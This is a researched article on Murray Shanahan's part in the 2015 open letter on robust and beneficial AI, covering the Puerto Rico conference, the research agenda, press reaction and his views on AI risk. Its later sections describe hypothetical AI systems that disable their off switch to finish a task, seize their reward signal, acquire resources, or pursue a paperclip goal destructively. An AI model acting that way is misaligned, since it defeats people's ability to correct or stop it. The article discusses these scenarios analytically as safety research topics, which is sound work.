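# Murray Shanahan and the 2015 open letter on AI research priorities

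## How Shanahan came to sign the letter

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge announced an open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". It called for more research on making AI systems reliable and good for society. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) put the number of signatories that day at over 70. One of them was Murray Shanahan, Professor of Cognitive Robotics at Imperial College London. CSER named him among its advisers who had signed, along with the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter's web page, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also lists him under "Prominent Signatories".

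A signature on a short collective letter is weak evidence of what the signer believes, but there is other evidence of Shanahan's views. He sat on the committee for the conference that produced the letter, commented on the longer research agenda attached to it, and had been speaking publicly about AI for several years.

### Career

Shanahan earned a first-class degree in computer science at Imperial in 1984 and a doctorate at Cambridge in 1988. According to *Professor Murray Shanahan*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he then held research positions at Imperial until 1995 and at Queen Mary & Westfield College until 1998, before returning to Imperial as a lecturer in electrical engineering. He rejoined Imperial's Department of Computing in 2005 and became a full professor in 2006.

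Until around 2000, Shanahan worked in classical, symbolic AI, which tries to get intelligent behaviour out of explicit statements and logical rules. He then turned to the brain and the body's role in thinking. He described the newer work to Imperial's student newspaper as building computer models, typically simulations of large numbers of neurons in a complex network (Ratcliffe, 2015, *Artificial Intelligence with a Consciousness*). His book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) came out of this period. By the time of the letter he had finished another, *The Technological Singularity*, which MIT Press published later in 2015.

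Neither line of work was deep learning, which had set off the excitement about AI in those years. Shanahan had long experience of the field and a strong interest in minds generally, but he was not building the systems in the news. He was a university professor when he signed the letter. Two years later, in 2017, he joined DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, and kept his Imperial chair part-time, according to Edge's *Murray Shanahan*. Imperial College London's *Biography* gives his present post as principal research scientist at Google DeepMind.

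### Terms and institutions

The debate Shanahan had joined uses a few key terms. Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, rather than in one narrow skill such as chess. Shanahan (2015), in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, defined it slightly more strictly, as AI that would match a typical human being in every, or almost every, intellectual sphere and might surpass all humans in a few. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would follow if an AI could repeatedly improve its own design, with each version better than the last at designing the next. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

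The familiar worry is that human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion, which will produce a superintelligence that people cannot control. Someone can expect human-level AI but doubt the explosion, or accept both and think the outcome manageable. Agreeing that the subject deserves research does not commit a person to any of these claims.

Three institutions had taken up the subject by 2015. FLI was founded in 2014 by a group that included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn had also founded CSER, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, to study threats to humanity's survival. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose founding director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on the long-term risks and possibilities of new technology. Tallinn also gave it money, according to the participants' biographies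 in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Shanahan's formal tie to this small, closely connected group was his advisory role at CSER.

### In the debate before 2015

Shanahan had written on the subject by 2012, when he published the article *Satori Before Singularity*. The best guide to what came next is his own list of engagements, a web page titled *Outreach* that he stopped updating in March 2017. It gives dates and venues but rarely topics.

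On 24 February 2014 Shanahan chaired a session at a meeting on autonomous military technologies at Chatham House, the London policy institute. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Chatham House conference*, the topic was whether to hand decisions about targeting and attack over to machines. The lawyer Charles Blanchard, a former General Counsel of the US Air Force who sat on a panel there, recalled in *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House* (2014) that the participants included advocates of a ban, technologists on both sides, government officials and experts in the law of war. The meeting ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. Shanahan's part is therefore known from his own list, and his remarks are not known. His role at the meeting does show that his interest extended beyond machines cleverer than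 people, since autonomous weapons don't need to be that intelligent.

Two months later, on 22 April, he gave a presentation to the French Senate. Shanahan records no topic for it.

The event most relevant to the letter took place at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London on 3 July 2014. The RSA billed Nick Bostrom as the speaker and Shanahan as the chair, and the Future of Humanity Institute advertised the evening as Bostrom presenting his new book, *Superintelligence*. Shanahan's own list has him "in discussion with Nick Bostrom", which sounds more like a debate.

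Bostrom's case went roughly as follows. Humans owe their dominance to capabilities that other animals' brains lack, so machines that surpassed humans in general intelligence could become extremely powerful and might escape control. Human-level AI could be a long way off. Once it arrived, though, superintelligence would probably follow soon after. 33rd Square's

 report of the talk, *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), quotes him as taking seriously a gap of "hours, minutes or days" as well as one of a few years, and as not expecting decades. The report covers Bostrom's argument only, with nothing from the chair. Chairing the evening put Shanahan close to the argument six months before the letter, but it is no sign that he accepted it.

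He was also advising on the film *Ex Machina*, in which a young programmer tests whether a humanoid robot is conscious. The director, Alex Garland, had read *Embodiment and the Inner Life* and, according to Ratcliffe, contacted Shanahan for technical help. The book inspired Garland as he wrote the screenplay, according to Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). The film reached cinemas within weeks of the letter's appearance, and both kept Shanahan busy with journalists.

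On 2 December 2014, Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and Shanahan responded the same day on BBC television, the World Service and the BBC's website.

### The Puerto Rico conference

A month later, Shanahan was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The aim was to bring AI researchers from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. FLI and CSER organised it with funding from Tallinn, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge blog post from the week of the letter.

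The organisers kept the press out, applied the Chatham House rule here too, and promised not to share anybody's talk or statements without permission. Many speakers allowed FLI to post their slides, so the public record of the conference covers the talks well but includes almost none of the discussion.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the conference had four themes, each with a three-hour session: the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics.

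Shanahan was one of eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Three of the others, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had founded DeepMind. Eric Horvitz came from Microsoft and Peter Norvig from Google. The remaining five were professors: Erik Brynjolfsson and Tegmark of MIT, Francesca Rossi of Padua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell. Shanahan was the only member from a British university. How the committee divided its work is not public, so it is unknown how far he shaped the themes or the guest list.

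All eleven signed the letter. Ten of them appear among FLI's prominent signatories, and CSER's announcement names the eleventh, Tegmark. People who help organise a conference normally sign the statement that comes out of it, so Shanahan would have had to explain a refusal more than a signature. His decision to join the committee was more telling, since it presumably took more effort than signing and he made it before the letter was public.

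On the afternoon of Sunday 4 January, Shanahan sat on the panel for the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" According to the programme, the session was about what outcomes would be likely if such an explosion happened, what people could do now to improve the odds of a good outcome, and whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. Legg, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on the panel with Shanahan. Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, had argued in a 1993 essay that creating superhuman AI would end the human era. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on how to make very capable AI safe.

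Bostrom's slides, which give some idea of what the panel considered, included surveys on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. In the combined answers, the estimated chance of its arrival was 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom then separated that question from the speed of the "takeoff" to superintelligence, which could be fast (minutes to days), intermediate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries).

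Some people in the room had not come to defend the idea of an intelligence explosion. Selman and Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2008–09, and one of its subgroups had reported overall scepticism about the idea, while still wanting more research. Shanahan's place on the Puerto Rico panel therefore does not show whether he leaned towards the idea or against it. Panellists who had not given a talk typically made brief opening remarks before the general discussion. If Shanahan made any, the confidentiality rule has kept them private.

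### His part in the research agenda

The letter is short and refers readers to the research agenda for examples. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the agenda with input from people at the conference. The later, published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), thanks Shanahan and seventeen other named people for "valuable feedback". It credits two more, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, with major input to the first draft. So Shanahan commented on the agenda but was not one of its authors, and the acknowledgement does not identify any passage he changed.

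The agenda also cites *The Technological Singularity* twice, as a forthcoming book. The first citation is one of seven supporting a passage on the economic effects of AI, which could include more inequality and unemployment. The second is in the part on long-term control, where Russell and colleagues report an argument that very capable AI systems, working on a task by themselves, will often become harder to keep under meaningful human control. They attribute the argument to four works, one by Shanahan, two by Bostrom and one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

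The second citation is more informative than the thanks. It shows that the drafters believed Shanahan had made, or at least set out, one of the central arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and that they knew this before the book was published. But the citation is one of four given together, so it doesn't show how likely Shanahan thought the problem was or what qualifications he attached to it.

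### The date of the letter

FLI's page for the letter, which lists 11,251 signatures, now shows a misleading date of 28 October 2015. FLI's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January 2015, as is CSER's, and the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) followed on 12 January. FLI's page about the conference is likewise dated 12 October, though the event was held in January. The October dates most likely record when FLI put the pages into their present form. A reprint in the last 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), adds to the confusion.

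CSER named Shanahan as a signatory on 11 January, six days after the conference ended, so he was among the first to sign, before the thousands who added their names online.

Shanahan is not known to have said why he signed the letter, though he had many chances to do so that month. He lists interviews with Channel 4 News on 20 January and with *The Guardian*, *Dazed* and Film 4 at some point in January, as well as a quotation in the *New Statesman* of 23 January. On the evening of the Channel 4 News interview, he was also on a panel at a *Guardian* screening of *Ex Machina*.

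## What the letter asked for and what signing it meant

Shanahan did not explain why he signed the letter, so its text is the best guide to what he endorsed. It is four paragraphs long and contains four main claims.

The letter begins by saying that AI research is advancing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. As evidence, it lists recent successes in areas such as speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and driverless cars. It adds that investment should speed up progress, because once a technique is commercially useful, even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money and will attract more investment.

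The signatories say the benefits could be huge. They argue that civilisation is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with tools that magnify it. They call the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable".

Before the letter, the field had mostly developed techniques without regard to what people would use them for. The signatories want more research on making AI beneficial and robust, alongside the work on making it more capable. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," they write in the text on the Future of Life Institute's page. They say this research is timely and that there are already concrete things to work on.

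A sceptic in 2015 was most likely to dispute that last claim. A researcher who thought AI was still too primitive for useful safety research should not have signed, but most others could. The letter doesn't call for a pause or for regulation, give a date for human-level AI, or claim that extinction is likely. It doesn't mention superintelligence, and its strongest word for the dangers is "pitfalls". According to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, an early news report, the signatories were not calling for a ban on AI research. FLI did not call for a prohibition on superintelligence until 2025.

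### The short-term research agenda

Russell and colleagues detail the priorities in the research agenda, which divides them into short-term and long-term. The short-term priorities cover economics, law and ethics, and computer science.

The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how that will affect wages and inequality, and which policies might help, from apprenticeships to a basic income. Russell and colleagues also wanted research on better economic measures, since GDP per person might be a poor guide to how people fare in a heavily automated economy.

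Russell and colleagues use driverless cars to show why liability law matters. About 40,000 people a year were dying on US roads. If the cars halved that number, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The same part covers privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and autonomous weapons, the subject of the Chatham House meeting where Shanahan had chaired a session. It asks whether a ban on such weapons would be enforceable and how to define "meaningful human control", but takes no side on whether they should be banned.

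The computer science part is about robustness, which means that a system reliably behaves as people intend. It covers four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system has the properties its designers specified ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wants ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
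- Control: keeping people able to correct the system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

Verification had already worked for some ordinary software. Engineers had proved that an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, met its formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. But such a proof assumes a machine whose workings are fixed and known. A robot operates in surroundings that its designers only partly know, and if it learns, they can't be sure in advance what it will learn to do.

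Even a flawless proof would leave a gap. A verification theorem for an AI system has this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world and ψ for their requirements. The theorem can be true while the system does harm, because φ or ψ may be wrong. Suppose φ for a driverless car includes the assumption that other vehicles stop at red lights. If one of them doesn't, the theorem remains true but guarantees nothing about what the car will do. If ψ is wrong, the system does what its designers required, but people dislike the result.

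Russell and colleagues illustrate a faulty ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The designers ask the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, but it can also empty its container, so it collects the dirt, dumps it on the floor and collects it again. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, one pass over the floor scores 100 grams, while ten rounds of collecting and dumping score 1,000. Proving that this robot maximises its score would therefore show that it will misbehave.

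The fix is to reward a clean floor instead of collected dirt, because dumping dirt then lowers the score. Finding that fix requires knowing what vacuum cleaners are for. Verification could not have found it, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check ψ against.

On security, Russell and colleagues expected attackers both to target AI systems and to use them. On control, they proposed using automated cars to test ways of passing control between a machine and a person.

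### The long-term research agenda

The long-term part applies if there is a non-negligible chance that researchers will build systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues reconsider the same four problems for such systems.

Validity then becomes largely a matter of human values. Designers can't write down everything people care about. They are far from able to turn even a body of law into a goal for a machine, and the result would be unsatisfactory anyway, because lawmakers assume that people will interpret the law flexibly. A system might instead learn what people value. One suggested method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's preferences from their behavior, but it relies on the strong assumption that the person is rational or nearly so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by pursuing a reward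 signal, and a sufficiently capable system might take control of the signal and neglect the task.

The main worry about control is that a system will resist being switched off. It could do so without fearing death or disliking people. For example, a system might have a 90% chance of finishing its task if left running and no chance if switched off. If there is a one-in-five chance that people will switch it off, its overall chance of success is 72%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, so a system that picks the best action for completing the task would disable the switch. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought that work on designing one looked tractable. Similar reasoning suggests that systems with quite different goals would all try to acquire resources, since resources help with most tasks.

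Russell and colleagues discuss an intelligence explosion at the end and don't predict one. They quote the sceptical AAAI panel and a Stanford study that listed loss of control over AI as a research topic. They add that new work could "extend or critique" what groups such as Yudkowsky's institute had begun. A researcher who thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was mistaken could therefore have worked under this heading.

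### The home-insurance argument

Russell and colleagues justify spending on the long-term problems by comparing it to home insurance. A house probably won't burn down, but a modest premium is still sensible. Likewise, they argue, the chance that researchers will succeed in building very capable AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment. The comparison was already in the version of the agenda that the Future of Life Institute dated 23 January 2015.

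"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites two experts who wrongly ruled things out as evidence that the chance isn't negligible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. These are good examples against confident denial, but they are hand-picked. Plenty of experts have also predicted technologies that never arrived, so the examples don't show how large the chance is.

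The argument is easier to test with numbers. Let p be the chance of an AI disaster if nobody does the research, r the share of that risk which the research would remove, L the loss from a disaster and C the cost of the research. On average, the spending pays for itself if

p × r × L > C.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that very capable AI arrives and a 10% chance that it then causes a disaster, so that p is 1%. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion and the research costs $10 million, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the research pays for itself if it removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk. But if p is one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million, and the research would have to remove all of the risk to break even.

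So the insurance argument depends on a non-negligible probability of disaster. Russell and colleagues discuss a different probability, the chance that researchers will succeed in building very capable AI. The argument would be much weaker for someone who thought success likely but disaster very unlikely.

The value of r is harder to defend. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and they pay out after a fire. Safety research, like a sprinkler system, is worth having only if it works, and in 2015 nobody knew whether it would. Open Philanthropy, an American funder that helped pay for the first research grants after the letter, said the biggest risk of its own grant was that the work might not contribute anything useful to AI safety. It thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would matter, so it welcomed a wide range of them. Funding a wide range is sensible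 when r is unknown, but it doesn't show that r is above zero.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, wrote in a February 2015 post on FLI's website that human-level AI was decades away according to most experts, and possibly centuries, but that "we need that time." Research done decades early may be about the wrong kind of system. Better verification and security would still be useful for driverless cars even if very capable AI never arrived, so only the purely long-term work depends on the insurance argument.

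### Headlines and Musk's gift

Some of the press coverage was far more dramatic than the letter. The BBC headlined its story *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the signatories had asked for more research and promised no restraint. Statt (2015) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, on the technology site CNET, about preparing for the time "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people, a prediction the signatories had not made. The AFP report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*, was more measured, but it attributed to the letter several concerns, including autonomous weapons and loss of control, that appear only in the research agenda.

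Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was an angry response to this coverage. Its writer called the letter "pretty bloodless" and the BBC's headline a falsehood, and complained that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who worked on the letter or the agenda. Selman, who had contributed to both, told the magazine that the purpose was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software illegally searching an applicant's data. Selman said one could worry about superintelligence, but "it's not that big of a worry for us", and studying it was a job for "a few people". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

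On 15 January, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". In a video announcement, Musk also spoke of scenarios from which human civilisation would not recover. Selman had hoped to quieten such talk. Popular Science added an update admitting that the article had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

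Selman and Musk had signed the same text but gave it very different emphases. The money went to a mix of projects that resembled the agenda. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would fund technical work on AI, with the rest going to fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants for the first round. About $6 million of the funding came from Musk, and Open Philanthropy records contributing $1,186,000. Three projects were about learning human preferences from behaviour. Others dealt with explaining AI decisions to people, the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

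### The "anti-AI" charge

In the published version of the agenda, Russell and colleagues report that their proposals "have been called 'anti-AI'", without naming the critics, and they "vigorously contest" the description. They reply that AI will have more influence on society as its capabilities grow, and that AI researchers have a duty to make that influence beneficial and are able to do so. The version of 23 January 2015 doesn't include this passage, so they added it after the letter had met with some opposition.

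The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made a similar charge in December 2015. It nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, and they won the following month with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) argued that doomsday scenarios erode support for AI research by frightening policymakers and the public. It also conceded that hardly anyone was investing as much in AI research as Musk.

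Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called it "rather bizarre" to describe the people behind the beneficial-AI agenda as Luddites and "AI detractors". This is a convincing reply to the name-calling, since the signatories included many of the people building AI. It answers ITIF's worry about public fear less well, because that worry doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The January headlines had shown how easily even a mild text could feed that fear, but they were a poor reason to blame the letter, which contains no doomsday scenario.

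AI safety research later became much more respectable. In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave Russell a $25,000 prize, partly for "leadership in creating the field of AI safety", according to the association's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025).

### Who signed, and what they agreed on

The letter had over 70 signatories when it was announced in January 2015. Within weeks it had more than 6,000, according to the University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Newsletter* (2015), which called the letter "rather modest" and noted that anyone could sign it online. The editor of *AI Magazine* reported nearly 7,000 in the issue published on 31 December 2015. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 11,251 signatures in 2026, so more than half came in the first few weeks, when the letter was in the news.

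The total includes people who described themselves as filmmakers, students, futurists and health-care professionals, among other things, so it is not a count of experts. The early names are more informative. *AI Magazine* printed them in what its editor said was the order of signing, with Shanahan twenty-first. The order may not mean much, though, since colleagues from the same institutes appear together in blocks, as if somebody had sorted the list.

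Some of those early signatories disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had warned for years that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, thought people with such fears were confusing intelligence with autonomy, as Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that month. He later called existential fears about AI "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*.

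Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, were another unlikely pair of signatories. Etzioni made the same point as LeCun about autonomy, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He later attacked Bostrom's use of expert surveys, and MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet Etzioni had good reason to sign. In a 1994 paper that Russell and colleagues quote, he and Daniel Weld had argued that society would reject autonomous software agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe, a view that doesn't depend on expecting a superintelligence.

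A signature is decent evidence that the signer thought research on safe and beneficial AI was worth doing in 2015, but very poor evidence of how worried the signer was. Suppose an AI researcher is equally likely to be alarmed or unalarmed about superintelligence, and that 90% of alarmed researchers and 80% of unalarmed ones would sign if asked. Learning that the researcher signed then raises the probability of alarm only from 50% to about 53%. These percentages are made up, but the real signing rates may well have been close together, since both LeCun and Yudkowsky signed.

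A small survey from the time suggests the same. The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence asked its students, staff, alumni and associates several questions about AI, and a little over 70 replied. The institute acknowledged that the survey was unscientific. Eleven respondents were current or former faculty members. Nine of the eleven said that AI would not threaten human existence, and seven said that research into its possible harms was worthwhile, so at least five held both views.

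## What Shanahan himself argued about AI risk

Shanahan spoke to the BBC about AI risk on 2 December 2014, the day of Hawking's warning about full AI and less than six weeks before the letter came out. He said that AI researchers did not see a substantial worry, while the public saw a much bigger one, and that "the right place to be is probably in-between those two extremes". He did not expect human-level AI within the next 10 to 20 years, but he thought it was probably a good idea for researchers to start thinking about the issues Hawking and others had raised.

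The letter's position is similar, and these remarks are the closest thing to an explanation of why he signed it. But they are only a few sentences in a news story, and "in-between" is vague enough that someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both use it.

Shanahan was familiar with the idea that a distant or unlikely event could deserve attention now. In 2012 he published one of 26 commentaries on an article about the intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers. In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of such an explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it. He counted Shanahan's commentary among about eleven that leaned towards expecting an explosion or at least discussed it sympathetically. In about four others the writers thought it likely,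 and in about seven they rejected the idea outright.

### Two routes to human-level AI

On 20 February 2015, forty days after the letter, Shanahan gave a public seminar for CSER in Cambridge. *Minds Like Ours* (Shanahan, 2015), the abstract for the talk, began by warning, as writers on AI risk often do, against assuming that an AI will resemble a person. He thought this was right about an AI that engineers design from first principles. He expected such an AI to reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could improve its own design.

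But engineers could also try to make a human-level AI human-like, so that its mind works as a human's does. The most obvious way is to base its architecture on the human brain. "Human-level" describes only what a system can do, so a human-level AI might draft contracts as well as a lawyer without wanting anything that a lawyer wants.

Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity* (2015) includes chapters called "Whole brain emulation", which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer in detail, and "Engineering AI". The last chapter is called "Heaven or hell". According to the publisher's summary from Penguin Random House, he wanted to explore a range of scenarios rather than make predictions.

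Shanahan explained his motives more directly in Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*. He wanted people to know that human-level AI might arrive this century, and thought its consequences could be so great that people should start discussing them even if the technology was decades away. He said "We don't know" whether it would be human-like or "an alien sort of intelligence". When he began the book a couple of years earlier, few people even in AI knew the basic arguments.

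### Paperclips and evil machines

Shanahan's objection to science fiction follows from the difference between the two routes. Science fiction tends to treat an AI as if it were a person and then make it evil, which he said makes a good story but doesn't help anyone work out what the technology might be like. He made the point to Nancy Mendoza, of Imperial's press office, in an interview about the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-led research centre he had joined.

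Shanahan preferred Bostrom's thought experiment about paperclips. Somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and leaves it to find the best method. It becomes so good at the job that it uses up the Earth's resources and eventually those of outer space. The AI doesn't have to hate anyone for this to happen. The destruction is a side effect of following the instruction, and the person who gave the instruction failed to foresee it.

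In Bostrom's story the fault lies in the machine's goal, as it did with the robot vacuum cleaner in the research agenda. People should therefore look for faults in a machine's goal as well as for malice, because a machine with no hostile feelings could still be dangerous, and its owners couldn't detect the fault from its polite behavior. The example doesn't show that anyone would build such a machine, or that it could get hold of so much material before people stopped it.

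Shanahan objected to using science fiction as a forecast, but he told Mendoza that he still loved it. He said that stories like *Ex Machina*, which he traced back through *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus, have an important role in social criticism of new technology.

### Would a human-like AI be safe?

The paperclip machine is the kind of AI that engineers design from first principles. If that design is the problem, a human-like AI seems like a solution. A human factory manager told to make as many paperclips as possible would not melt down the delivery vans, because the manager knows roughly what the owners meant and cares what happens to other people. People also spend their lives learning to predict one another. They might be able to understand an AI with a brain-like architecture in the same way, and Shanahan thought such an AI might be capable of empathy.

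Humans are not safe either, as Chalmers pointed out in his reply to another commentator, the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had suggested that contracts and laws could keep the peace between people and machines, as they do between older and younger generations. Chalmers answered that the machines would be far more powerful than people, so they might gain little by honoring such agreements. He doubted that even human-like values would be enough, citing human societies' invasions of indigenous peoples' lands. The invaders had human brains and were capable of empathy, but this often did little to protect their victims.

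Shanahan's suggestion can still be defended against this objection in a weaker form. A human-like AI would be the better choice if it were safer than an alien one, even if it weren't safe. Human conquerors have sometimes felt shame, which a paperclip maximiser could not, and have sometimes made treaties or listened to critics at home.

That defence works only while the AI stays human-like, and it might not stay that way for long. Suppose engineers emulate a brain and run it a thousand times faster. It would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and if a person took ten seconds to answer it, the wait would feel like nearly three hours. It could also copy itself or edit its own memories. Its behaviour might soon be as hard to predict as that of a machine designed from scratch.

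Shanahan's own philosophy adds to the doubt. *Satori Before Singularity*, his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him. On this view, understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture as well as brain wiring. A brain-like program with no body, childhood or neighbours would share only part of that. Engineers could try to supply the rest with a robot body or a detailed virtual world, but this is a much bigger job than copying a brain. Human-likeness would probably make an AI easier to understand, at least at first, but it is a poor guarantee of safety.

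### The problem of suffering

Shanahan himself raised a different difficulty at the end of his abstract, where he asks whether we really want to create something that is "not only capable of empathy, but also capable of suffering". If the two come together, giving an AI empathy to make it less dangerous to people also makes it possible for people to wrong it. Its makers would have to consider how testing, copying or switching it off affected it.

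Wanting to relieve suffering may not require the capacity to suffer. A doctor can recognise pain and want to relieve it without being in pain. But a being that had never suffered might only recognise the signs of suffering, and that would not be enough to make it safe, since a torturer recognises them too.

In the 2012 article, Shanahan suggested that creative, open-ended thinking may require a huge number of parallel processes working together as an integrated whole. He wrote that when such a whole has a purpose that can be thwarted, it is natural to speak of its consciousness and capacity for suffering. If he was right, any sufficiently clever AI might be able to suffer, even one not based on the brain. He presented this as a plausible claim and didn't try to prove it. The weakest step is the one from being integrated to being able to suffer, because a system could be tightly integrated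 and feel nothing.

### An AI without an ego

*Satori Before Singularity*, from 2012, describes an AI that might be less dangerous because it lacks a human trait, the ego. "Satori" is a Zen Buddhist word for awakening. The paper's main argument is almost the opposite of the idea Shanahan raised at the Cambridge seminar in 2015, when he asked whether an AI might be less dangerous if it were more like us. He rewrote the article after a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where he discussed the subject with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others, so he knew both men's arguments four years before Puerto Rico.

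The article describes four conditions that a mind can be in:

- Non-reflective: it can't tell how things seem from how they are. Human infants and many animals are like this.
- Pre-reflective: it can tell the difference, so it can test ideas and find out that it was wrong.
- Reflective: it has had René Descartes's frightening thought that everything might be an illusion except its own thinking. It comes to see itself as a self cut off from the world.
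- Post-reflective: it has worked through that thought and no longer believes in the separate self.

Shanahan thought that few humans, if any, had reached the last condition, because our brains evolved to look after one body and its offspring. An AI would not have that history. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher John Campbell and imagined a society of AIs that regularly split in two and merge with one another, with calm periods in between for connected thought. Such an AI would have little use for the idea of a lifelong self. It might conclude only that "there is thought", rather than "I think" as Descartes did.

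Shanahan saw no reason to expect a post-reflective AI to want to reproduce or modify itself. If every mind truly superior to ours became post-reflective, people might build one, but it would not build something better, and the intelligence explosion would stop after its first step.

Chalmers found it striking that these superior beings held the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views with which Shanahan was most sympathetic. He joked that, by the same reasoning, he could predict they would agree with his own view that mind and matter are distinct. He thought they were more likely to have philosophical insights nobody had anticipated. The criticism is fair, because Shanahan's case depends on there being only one path to a superior mind, and on that path leading to the views he already preferred.

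A more practical objection is that dangerous behaviour doesn't require an ego. The system in the research agenda that disables its off switch needs a goal and a way to compare actions, but it doesn't need to believe it has a self. A machine without self-concern could therefore still pursue a goal such as making paperclips.

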